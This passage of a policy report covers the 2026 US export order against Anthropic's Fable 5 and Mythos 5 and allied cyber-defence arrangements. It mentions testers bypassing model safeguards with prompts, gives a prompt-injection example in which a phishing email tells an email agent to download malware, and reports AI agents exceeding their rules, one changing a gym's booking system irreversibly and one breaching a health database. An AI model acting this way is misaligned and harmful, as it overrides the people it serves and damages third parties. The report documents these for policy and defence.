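Officials feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for hacking. In his letter, Lutnick named military intelligence users in China and Russia as a particular worry, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government had acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner.

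Anthropic replied that the report described only minor flaws, which weaker public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said no tester had found a method that broadly defeated the safeguards. It added that every company's safeguards have narrow gaps, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but CAISI does not appear to have published those tests.

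The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it. They may both be right. Anthropic dealt with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and the national security agencies, so it could have satisfied testers in one body and still alarmed officials in another.

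Some critics suspected a political motive. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that Washington was making a public example of the company. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling". He pointed out that the administration was loosening controls on advanced chips for China while cutting close allies off from Anthropic's models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

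Politics cannot be the whole explanation, because the government soon asked OpenAI, with which it had no such feud, to limit a new model too. The feud might explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI only a request, but another possible reason is that OpenAI agreed when asked and Anthropic, according to the official, had not.

### Doubts about the legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation also lets the department require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence users in countries of concern. The law firm thinks the department had some factual basis for that fear, given what the models can reportedly do. But the firm knows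 of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict foreigners everywhere.

Another problem is that customers never receive the model. It stays in a data centre, and they use it over the internet. The department's export bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. No court appears to have ruled before the department withdrew it, so the government could try the same approach again.

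In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 law. They also asked whether the department had held other companies' models to the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

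The export order was also hard to reconcile with Trump's executive order of 2 June, which had ruled out mandatory licensing. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported critics as saying that the export controls amounted to licensing.

### How Anthropic got its models back

| Model | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | No customers | No customers | Public worldwide |
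| Mythos 5 | No customers | Approved US organisations | Approved US organisations at first |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and other public models | All customers | All customers | All customers |

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and its co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the low profile of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, helped reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The exemption let a French engineer at an approved American power company use the model, for example, but did not extend to French power companies.

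Fable 5 took longer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 27 June that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve its return, although other agencies had judged it safe. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding work more often. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after what he called an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", but it was not clear which changes had persuaded officials.

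Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department kept the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

Anthropic says that when a model significantly advances abilities that matter for national security, the company will give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help test them. It will also tell officials about significant ways around its safeguards, let them read its threat intelligence reports before publication, join the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, and provide computing power for government research. The EU's Action Plan, by comparison,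 only calls for ENISA to explore how to help with sharing threat intelligence.

Anthropic did not say how many days of early access it would give, so its promises are about as vague as those in Britain's memoranda. But they are easier to enforce, because Lutnick has reserved the power to cut off Anthropic's foreign customers, whereas DSIT can do little if a company stops cooperating.

### The request to OpenAI

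On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. Wingrove and Metz report that the government approved the partners, but OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mayer Brown, says only that their participation "has been shared with the government".

OpenAI complied but did not want the arrangement to become permanent. The company said such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and "global partners", Axios reported. HSF Kramer doubts that such reviews are voluntary, because a company that declines one risks sudden export controls. OpenAI had just seen the government impose such controls on its main competitor, so it had good reason to agree.

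Both companies wanted a fixed procedure to replace case-by-case decisions. The White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Foreign agencies therefore could not tell when, or on what grounds, Washington might hold back the next model.

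### What allies lost and how they reacted

Every foreign customer lost Fable 5, and any foreign Glasswing member that had Mythos 5 lost it too. It is less clear what happened to the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic took the order to cover only the two new models, and two American members, Cisco and Dragos, confirmed they still had the preview, according to Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. But Lutnick's letter referred to "the Mythos or Fable models", which could include older versions.

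ENISA, which Heise, citing Bloomberg, lists among the participants that lost access, had only received an offer by then.

Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the ban had direct implications for defence. The Next Web also writes that British hospitals and financial firms had built Fable 5 into their work. Few can have depended on it much, because it had been out for only three days. The loss of Mythos 5 mattered more to security teams, who had no public model with the same abilities and as few restrictions.

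Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "nobody's done anything wrong", but that it would be wrong not to learn from the episode and diversify, Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) reported. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the United States held a "kill-switch" over essential technologies. His Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis wanted Europe to have its own language models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The European Commission asked for a solution that was not "discriminatory against partners", Grenada Chronicle reported. Three weeks later, the Commission promised a plan for cases in which a foreign government withdraws access.

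Some companies reacted faster than governments. Axios reported that businesses rushed to replace Fable 5 with competing models, including cheaper Chinese ones. The order was meant to keep American AI from China's military, but it will also have brought Chinese developers new customers if many of these businesses kept using their models.

The order also weakened America's position as a partner in cyber defence. On 22 June, the NSA (2026) published a joint statement in which the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies called for swift action on AI. At the time, the order still barred citizens of the other four countries from using Anthropic's two newest models.

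### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI's agreements with companies predate the export order. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST said then that the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025 and told it to pay more attention to AI's commercial potential, but it would still test models for safety and vulnerabilities. SSTI, a group that follows science and innovation policy, noted that voluntary agreements with developers remained part of CAISI's mandate.

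Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Meta had not signed by 24 June, when the White House was urging it to submit its models for review (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). The full texts of the agreements do not appear to be public, so it is unclear how early each company must provide a model or whether it can withhold one.

In the autumn the White House added a broader agreement with six frontier developers and set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry it out. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the companies create a body to set their own safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). It is not yet clear how such a body would divide the work with CAISI.

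The White House has also taken closer control of CAISI, now renamed CAISSI. Around April, Lutnick invited White House science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

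Closer White House control of testing could prevent a repeat of June 2026, when one part of the government reportedly approved a release that another then stopped. But foreign governments have less reason to trust a testing body that answers to the White House and does not publish its results.

Cairncross's office also sent the September request to hold new models back from Britain's AISI. The aim was to secure American systems first, and a senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model", Stan reports. The policy can't have been that consistent, because AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release earlier in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

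### The NSA and CISA

The NSA uses Anthropic's models and helps decide who else may have them. It had Mythos Preview by late April, and Anthropic's engineers reportedly help it use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that NSA reviewers were among those who raised concerns about the safeguards before the June order. An agency that uses a model to attack foreign networks has a reason to keep it from others, but there is no evidence that this influenced the NSA's advice.

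The order also had a defensive purpose. HSF Kramer cites a report that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems. The official who spoke to Axios on 12 June said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its security, perhaps within weeks. Allied governments needed to find the same kinds of flaws in their own networks, and the order took away a tool for doing so.

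CISA reportedly had no access to Mythos at first, even though the NSA did. That was odd, because CISA protects civilian agencies and advises the hospitals and utilities that are least able to defend themselves. Trump's order of 2 June gave CISA a larger role in getting defensive tools to these organisations.

### The accusation that Chinese companies copied American models

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory to help protect AI models. According to the NSA, the agencies accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American ones. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* that the agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

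To detect distillation, a provider has to find patterns across many accounts, because a single question usually looks harmless. The provider may still not know who controls those accounts, and an intelligence agency is better placed to find out. A public advisory can also alert other providers to the same customers.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). The talks came before the advisory, so the officials were stating China's general position, not answering the advisory's specific claims. Developers do commonly use distillation, often to make smaller versions of their own models. It is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the Chinese companies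 broke those terms, and whether they did so on the scale the agencies describe.

Sources also disagree about how much China gained from distillation. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If they are right, even perfect protection against copying would only slow Chinese developers down. Stricter identity checks and usage limits would help against distillation but would also make access harder for legitimate foreign defenders.

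## Memoranda with technology companies in Singapore and South Korea

South Korea's internet security agency, KISA, joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing ten days before the US export order of 12 June 2026 halted Korean participation. Singapore's government had no access to Mythos in spring 2026. It has signed memoranda with at least five American technology companies, on subjects ranging from threat intelligence to AI workshops for teachers.

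### Threat intelligence from Google and Amazon

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) agreed memoranda of cooperation with Google and Amazon Web Services in October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Google's memorandum covers AI-driven intelligence sharing, joint operations against malicious activity, technical work on AI security products, and training (Williams, 2025, *Google & CSA join forces to boost Singapore cyber resilience*). Amazon will also supply threat intelligence (CRN Asia, *CSA Singapore announces partnerships with Google, AWS and TRM Labs on cybersecurity*). The memoranda also expand joint responses to incidents (Md Nur, *Singapore teams up with Google, AWS and TRM Labs*). CSA already had a multi-year intelligence-sharing partnership with Microsoft (Microsoft, 2023).

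Such intelligence is useful because a cloud company sees attacks on customers in many countries. If Google notices an intruder at a foreign telecoms company, it can describe the intruder's tools to CSA, which can look for them in Singapore. CSA does not need a frontier model to do this, and neither memorandum, as reported, provides for access to one before release or with fewer safeguards.

CSA's most specific published result concerns phone scams. In the speech *Cyber Public*, Ong (2026), one of the agency's assistant chief executives, credits Google's fraud protection with blocking 2.9 million malicious apps. That figure probably counts attempted installations, since Williams reports 2.78 million attempts by September 2025 but only about 48,000 different apps. Ong also cites Operation Cyber Guardian, the response to a hacking group's attempt to break into Singapore's four major telecoms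 operators. The operation contained the incident without disrupting services, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA’s Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape* (2026). It is unclear how much intelligence from Google or Amazon contributed.

### What the memoranda of 2026 say about access to models

OpenAI signed a mainly economic memorandum with Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) in May 2026. OpenAI committed more than S$300 million, according to MDDI, and plans more than 200 roles at a Singapore laboratory that will help local organisations apply AI. OpenAI will also train engineers and support start-ups and small businesses. The ministry's announcement does not mention testing OpenAI's models or using them for cyber defence. Google signed a memorandum with MDDI the same month. That memorandum's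 aims include a secure ecosystem, but its main purpose is to deploy AI widely, according to w.media's *Google and Singapore ink MOU to deploy frontier AI at scale* (2026).

Of the memoranda, Microsoft's of 12 June deals most directly with access to frontier models. The company signed it with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates Singapore's digital industries. The two will develop methods and benchmarks for evaluating models, including how safely models behave in different languages, and exchange research findings. They will also write a white paper on how governments and infrastructure operators could get access to frontier models for purposes such as security testing. According to TechNode Global, the paper will cover what these users need and what providers have to consider. The European Commission wants its Blueprint to settle similar questions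 for Europe.

IMDA and Microsoft agreed only to "explore" a framework for access. Microsoft's agreements with the American and British AI institutes include joint testing of Microsoft's frontier models, according to *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft is not a leading developer like Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. It pointed out that Microsoft has its own models and offers OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud, Lee (2026) reported in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*. This access helps IMDA study released models, but Microsoft probably cannot share another company's unreleased models. Hours after the signing, the US government showed that it could override any access an American provider had promised.

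Anthropic signed a memorandum with MDDI on 14 October, on the sidelines of Singapore International Cyber Week. The memorandum provides for technical exchanges to evaluate Anthropic's models for safety and security. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of Asia-Pacific policy, said that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Google DeepMind, by comparison, has promised Britain's AISI priority access. Organisations in Singapore, like those elsewhere, can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

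| | CSA with Google and Amazon, October 2025 | MDDI with OpenAI, May 2026 | IMDA with Microsoft, June 2026 | MDDI with Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Defence against attacks | Economic growth and skills | Research on AI safety and security | Model evaluation and responsible adoption |
| Information shared | Threat intelligence | No security information announced | Research findings, best practices, governance frameworks | Technical exchanges; details unpublished |
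| Model access | AI security tools; no early access announced | Coding tools for training; no security access announced | A framework to explore | No priority access to unreleased models |
| Money | Unpublished | More than S$300 million from OpenAI | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Duration | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Legal force | Unpublished; normally none | Unpublished; normally none | Unpublished; normally none | Unpublished; normally none |

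Singapore does not seem to have gained early access to Mythos through its financial ties to Anthropic. GIC, the country's sovereign wealth fund, led a US$30 billion investment round in the company in February 2026, but MDDI told parliament in May that the government had no access to the model and that it knew of no local bank that had.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) announced no new memorandum with a company at Cyber Week. Its *Press Releases* list agreements with other governments and an exercise with Google in which officials and infrastructure operators worked through the risks of AI agents.

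At the conference, Singapore's ministers asked for prompt notice when an AI system causes an incident, which the memoranda do not clearly provide. An OpenAI agent had breached an Australian health database in June, but the public did not learn of it until Australia's prime minister disclosed it in September. K Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon on 13 October. He asked them for immediate transparency and early warnings, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026) reports that other countries made the same request to Anthropic and OpenAI at a closed-door meeting.

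Shanmugam said the companies had generally shown "an attitude of cooperation", according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* (2026). Sellitto said the next day that Anthropic would share information about incidents as quickly as it responsibly could, which leaves Anthropic to decide how long it may wait. Shanmugam compared advanced AI security tools to powerful weapons and thought there was good reason to control who gets them. He did not ask for the models to be open to everyone.

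### The letter to infrastructure owners

On 5 May CSA wrote to the boards and senior leaders of every owner of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services in 11 sectors. It told them to review their cyber risks in light of AI-enabled attacks. MDDI (2026) described the letter to parliament that day and set out what the government expected of organisations generally:

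- Update risk assessments to allow for the shorter time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack.
- Find every system the organisation runs, including forgotten ones that are still connected to the internet.
- Patch faster, and monitor continuously instead of relying on periodic audits.
- Control the organisation's own use of AI, especially where it touches sensitive data or critical systems.
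- Use AI to detect and respond to attacks.

The ministry said organisations should not leave this to their IT teams alone. Writing to the board puts the request before the people who can approve a service interruption or pay to replace an old system.

CSA had to give this advice without testing Mythos. MDDI told parliament that the government used published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with AI companies to judge the risk, and was working with partners who had the model. CSA had already warned on 15 April that frontier models could reportedly cut the time needed to find flaws and write exploits from months to hours. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), CSA had seen no sign of attackers misusing the models in this way.

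This evidence was enough to support general advice. The ministry told parliament that Mythos was part of a steady progression and that GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities, which fits the two models' similar scores in AISI's tests. Infrastructure owners should patch faster whichever model an attacker uses. But like Germany's BSI in April, CSA could not check which flaws Mythos would find in its own country's systems.

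CSA has more power to follow up its advice than Britain's NCSC, because the Cybersecurity Act lets it direct infrastructure owners to act. By the end of June it had begun technical training for their security staff. By the end of 2027, all owners must also obtain CSA's Cyber Trust mark, a security certification that covers the wider organisation as well as the critical systems. That deadline is distant for a threat that CSA measures in hours, but the certification concerns general security practice and does not excuse owners from patching sooner.

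In addition to relying on advice and memoranda, Singapore's government was adapting tools from industry and building its own AI to find flaws and test patches, MDDI said, so that it would not depend on any one outside party. It was trying these tools within government and planned to extend them to infrastructure owners. The national cybersecurity strategy launched in October aims to use the "best available" AI models, according to CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026).

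### What KISA received from Anthropic

The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which responds to cyber incidents under South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, was using AI to find flaws before it joined Glasswing. In a test that officials described on 8 May, its team found seven vulnerabilities in a company's live service, and the AI got into an account by generating a new password. The company patched the flaws within days, according to DigitalToday. The testers also found that certain prompts could get around the AI's safeguards.

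On 3 June the ministry confirmed that KISA had secured access to Mythos through Glasswing, Reuters reported. According to The Korea Times' *Korea joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing for Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026), the agency was expected to receive Mythos Preview and related tools such as Claude Security. SK Telecom confirmed its membership the next day, and press reports also named Samsung Electronics and the chipmaker SK hynix as members.

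The ministry wanted KISA to help major Korean companies and institutions inspect their systems with AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government and Corporations Secure Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. This could be a good use of a single membership, because KISA could scan software for organisations too small to join Glasswing themselves.

Korean members had not begun actively using the model when the US order arrived, according to Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. Nam (2026) reports in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* that the order blocked access for KISA, SK Telecom and Samsung.

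These reports are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reading of the order, under which it covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not Mythos Preview, the model KISA was expecting. Anthropic may have offered its Korean members the newer model by then, or it may have withheld the older one from foreigners as a precaution. The press may also have confused the two. It is unclear when KISA regained access, and the agency does not appear to have published any findings from Mythos.

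### Anthropic's other Korean partnerships

By 18 June, with both models still suspended, Anthropic had opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum with the science ministry. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity*, the company will work with the Korea AI Safety Institute to evaluate its models' safety in Korean, and will share information about AI-enabled cyber threats. Tests in Korean are useful because safeguards that work in English may fail in another language. Anthropic will also give up to 60 researchers at a group of Korean universities access to Claude for work on AI safety and related subjects.

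The memorandum gives Korea a second link to Anthropic that does not depend on Mythos. During the suspension, Korean researchers could still use Anthropic's other public models, and the company could presumably still tell the ministry about attackers, but neither replaced Mythos as a tool for finding flaws.

Korea was also seeking alternatives. Its government had decided to join OpenAI's cybersecurity programme before KISA entered Glasswing, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. DigitalToday reported that some Korean companies were already using GPT-5.4-Cyber through Trusted Access. Korea's security industry association was planning a domestic version of Glasswing before the US order, according to Park (2026), in *[단독]보안업계 주도 한국판 '글래스윙' 이달 출범*. The government has since begun a project to develop a Korean cybersecurity model, nicknamed "K-Mythos". The association hopes to contribute the skills of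 340 security companies, according to Kim (2026), in *KISIA 회장 "한국, 보안 잘하는 나라...정부가 좋은 고객돼야"*.

Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, doubted that models from the country's broader programme to build its own AI could replace the world's leading ones. He told Nam that Korea should use its strength in chipmaking to secure access to American models. AI companies need Korea's memory chips, which gives it leverage that most countries lack, but this did not protect its Glasswing members in June.

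### Many memoranda or one access programme

A small state trying to find flaws in its own systems gains more from one access programme than from several memoranda like Singapore's. The published terms of those memoranda do not entitle CSA to run a restricted model on Singaporean software. Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), though KISA's share of them is unknown. No comparable figure exists for the memoranda, partly because much of what they provide is intelligence about attackers, whose value is harder to measure.

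The memoranda are more useful for spreading risk. If Google stopped sharing intelligence, CSA would still have Amazon and Microsoft. KISA's access to Mythos depended on one company and on the US government, and it lasted ten days before the order. Joining OpenAI's programme as well protects Korea against an order aimed only at Anthropic, but not against one that covers every American provider. KISA would need an open-weight model in reserve for that case.

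The two countries' positions have also become more alike. Korea now has a memorandum as well as Glasswing membership, and since October organisations in Singapore have been able to apply for Mythos models through the Cyber Verification Program. Singapore would probably gain more from a successful application than from a sixth memorandum. However, the US government helps review applications for the most restricted tier, so Singapore would depend on it there, as Korea does.

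Neither form of partnership makes companies install patches. In October 2026, after researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, South Korea raised its cyber alert for the private sector to the second of four levels. Korea Pro's *South Korea raises alert over global PHP flaw* (2026) reports that critics at a parliamentary audit said the government had reacted too slowly, and that companies had to patch their own systems. Singapore's authority to direct infrastructure owners could speed up patching at a power company or a bank, but it would not cover the thousands of smaller businesses that run the same software.

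## How the agencies work with one another: the Five Eyes, the G7 and bilateral memoranda

On 22 June 2026, six senior officials from the Five Eyes countries told business leaders to prepare quickly for attacks that use frontier AI. The six lead the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cybersecurity centres, CISA, and the NSA's cybersecurity directorate. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the Five Eyes cyber security agencies predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and change both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. At the time, a US order was keeping citizens of four of the five countries from using Anthropic's two newest models.

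Cybersecurity agencies often publish joint advice, but they have agreed on much less, at least in public, about sharing frontier AI models or passing on what providers tell them.

### What the Five Eyes agencies asked for

The officials asked boards and executives to treat cyber risk as their own responsibility and to give their security chiefs enough authority and money. They listed five practical steps:

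- Disconnect systems that do not need to be reachable from outside.
- Patch faster, especially industrial systems that companies update rarely.
- Deal with old systems that no longer receive security updates.
- Limit and regularly review who can get into critical systems.
- Rehearse the response to a break-in.

The officials conceded that none of these steps was new. They also told organisations to use AI to find flaws and spot unusual behaviour, but did not explain how a hospital could get a suitable model. The statement does not name any AI company, promise anyone access to a model or place any duty on the agencies.

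It is unclear exactly what the officials expect to happen within months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took their sentence to mean that the public would soon be able to get advanced hacking capabilities, which is more specific than what they wrote. CyberScoop also noted that the officials cited no classified sources. Their forecast is plausible without such sources, since CyberScoop put open models six to eight months behind those of the leading companies, and Britain's AISI has estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. But readers cannot tell whether the agencies know more than AISI has published.

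The statement was probably most useful to security staff who needed a reason to ask for money, but politicians could use it too. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the US House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop that the warning made it more urgent to help federal agencies and infrastructure operators use advanced American models. He was speaking only of American defenders, although allied officials had also signed the warning.

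### How joint guidance works

One or two agencies usually write joint guidance and then invite others to add their names. In November 2023 Britain's NCSC and the American agency CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed, including those of Germany, France, Singapore and South Korea. It covers how developers can protect an AI system while designing, building, releasing and running it. The main concern then was attacks on AI systems. By 2026 the agencies also had to advise on attackers who used AI and on AI systems that caused damage without being told to.

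Australia led the newest joint guidance on AI agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks with little human intervention. The American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies released it with Australia on 1 May, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*. A company working in all five countries therefore gets one set of recommendations instead of five that may conflict.

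The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), warns that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them. For example, an attacker could send a phishing message to a company that uses an agent to monitor its email. The message contains instructions meant for the agent, which follows them and downloads malware. This is called prompt injection, and it doesn't require any employee to click on anything.

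Joint guidance creates no legal duties, but it can influence what regulators and courts consider reasonable. A company that ignored advice from six government agencies could struggle to justify that after a break-in. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects compliance demands to grow, so it advises companies to keep records of how they reduced the risks (Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026)).

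The agencies also reuse the text in their national advice. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) referred organisations to it when recommending that they log what their defensive agents do and keep a way to stop them. The next month, an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and took another customer off a waiting list. It could not undo that change. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the Australian agency said its guidance had described this kind of behaviour.

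### Memoranda between governments

Governments also sign memoranda on cybersecurity, often through their cybersecurity agencies. Singapore renewed one with Australia on 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos. The Australian foreign ministry's cyber ambassador signed it, so the agency that wrote the guidance on AI agents is not formally a party. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore renews MoU with Australia to enhance Cyber Security Cooperation* (2026) lists joint exercises, training and mutual recognition of product security labels among the subjects, but does not mention AI.

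| Memorandum | Main subjects in the published summary | Is AI named? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore and Australia, February 2026 | Information exchange, exercises, training, security labels, smart cities | No |
| Singapore and Poland, October 2026 | Policy, information sharing, emerging technologies, smart cities | Not directly |
| Singapore and India, October 2026 | Information exchange, incident response, technology cooperation | No |
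| United States and Poland, October 2024 | Information sharing, incident response, secure design, emerging technologies | Yes |

Poland's digital ministry signed a memorandum with Singapore on 1 October, after a summer of disputes over frontier models. The memorandum's clause on "emerging technologies" probably covers AI, but the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore does not explain what the two sides will do under it. The ministry's older memorandum with the United States names AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Poland-United States of America Memorandum of Understanding concerning Cybersecurity*, but as one of several technologies whose development the two sides wanted to advance.

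A memorandum can still help against AI-enabled attacks if its summary doesn't mention AI. For example, if Australian officials learn that attackers are using a model against telecoms companies, a general clause on information exchange lets them warn Singapore. But none of the summaries provides for access to frontier models, and Singapore, Australia, Poland and India could hardly promise one another access to models that American companies control.

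The memoranda also do not guarantee that one partner will warn another of an incident. It is unknown, for example, whether Australian officials told Singapore about the OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health database before the public learned of it in September.

Officials from Singapore and the United States discussed AI-related risks and ways to improve information sharing at their fourth cyber dialogue on 13 October. Singapore has also promised S$30 million over five years to a Southeast Asian training centre whose subjects include the cybersecurity risks of AI.

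### The network of AI institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government bodies that test AI models. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they changed the name and made the United Kingdom the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

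Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have published three joint tests, all mainly meant to improve testing methods. For the first, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on standard questions in subjects such as maths and reading comprehension. The network reported that the teams recorded choices such as how much randomness they allowed in the answers, to see how different methods affected the results. The second, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), examined how well models' safeguards worked in languages including Farsi, Kiswahili and Korean.

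The third concerned AI agents and dealt partly with hacking. Britain's AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two unnamed open models 119 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time to see which affected the score. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of exercises mattered most. Raising the amount of text a model could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes.

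That last result did not hold for stronger models such as Mythos Preview, which was still improving near AISI's far higher token limit. Seah and colleagues had warned that this might happen. Their recommendation that testers first find the point where more tokens stop helping, then set the limit above it, still makes sense.

The testers also found mistakes in the tests. They searched the failed attempts for signs of technical faults, such as missing files or timeouts, and found them in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one exercise, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail. An institute that missed such mistakes could understate how dangerous a model was.

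Another part of the third test covered fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. The larger model behaved safely in 57% of tasks in English and 47% in Farsi. Canada's testers found that the models sometimes avoided harm in Farsi only because they failed to carry out the harmful instructions properly. The testers expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

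#### Who runs the tests

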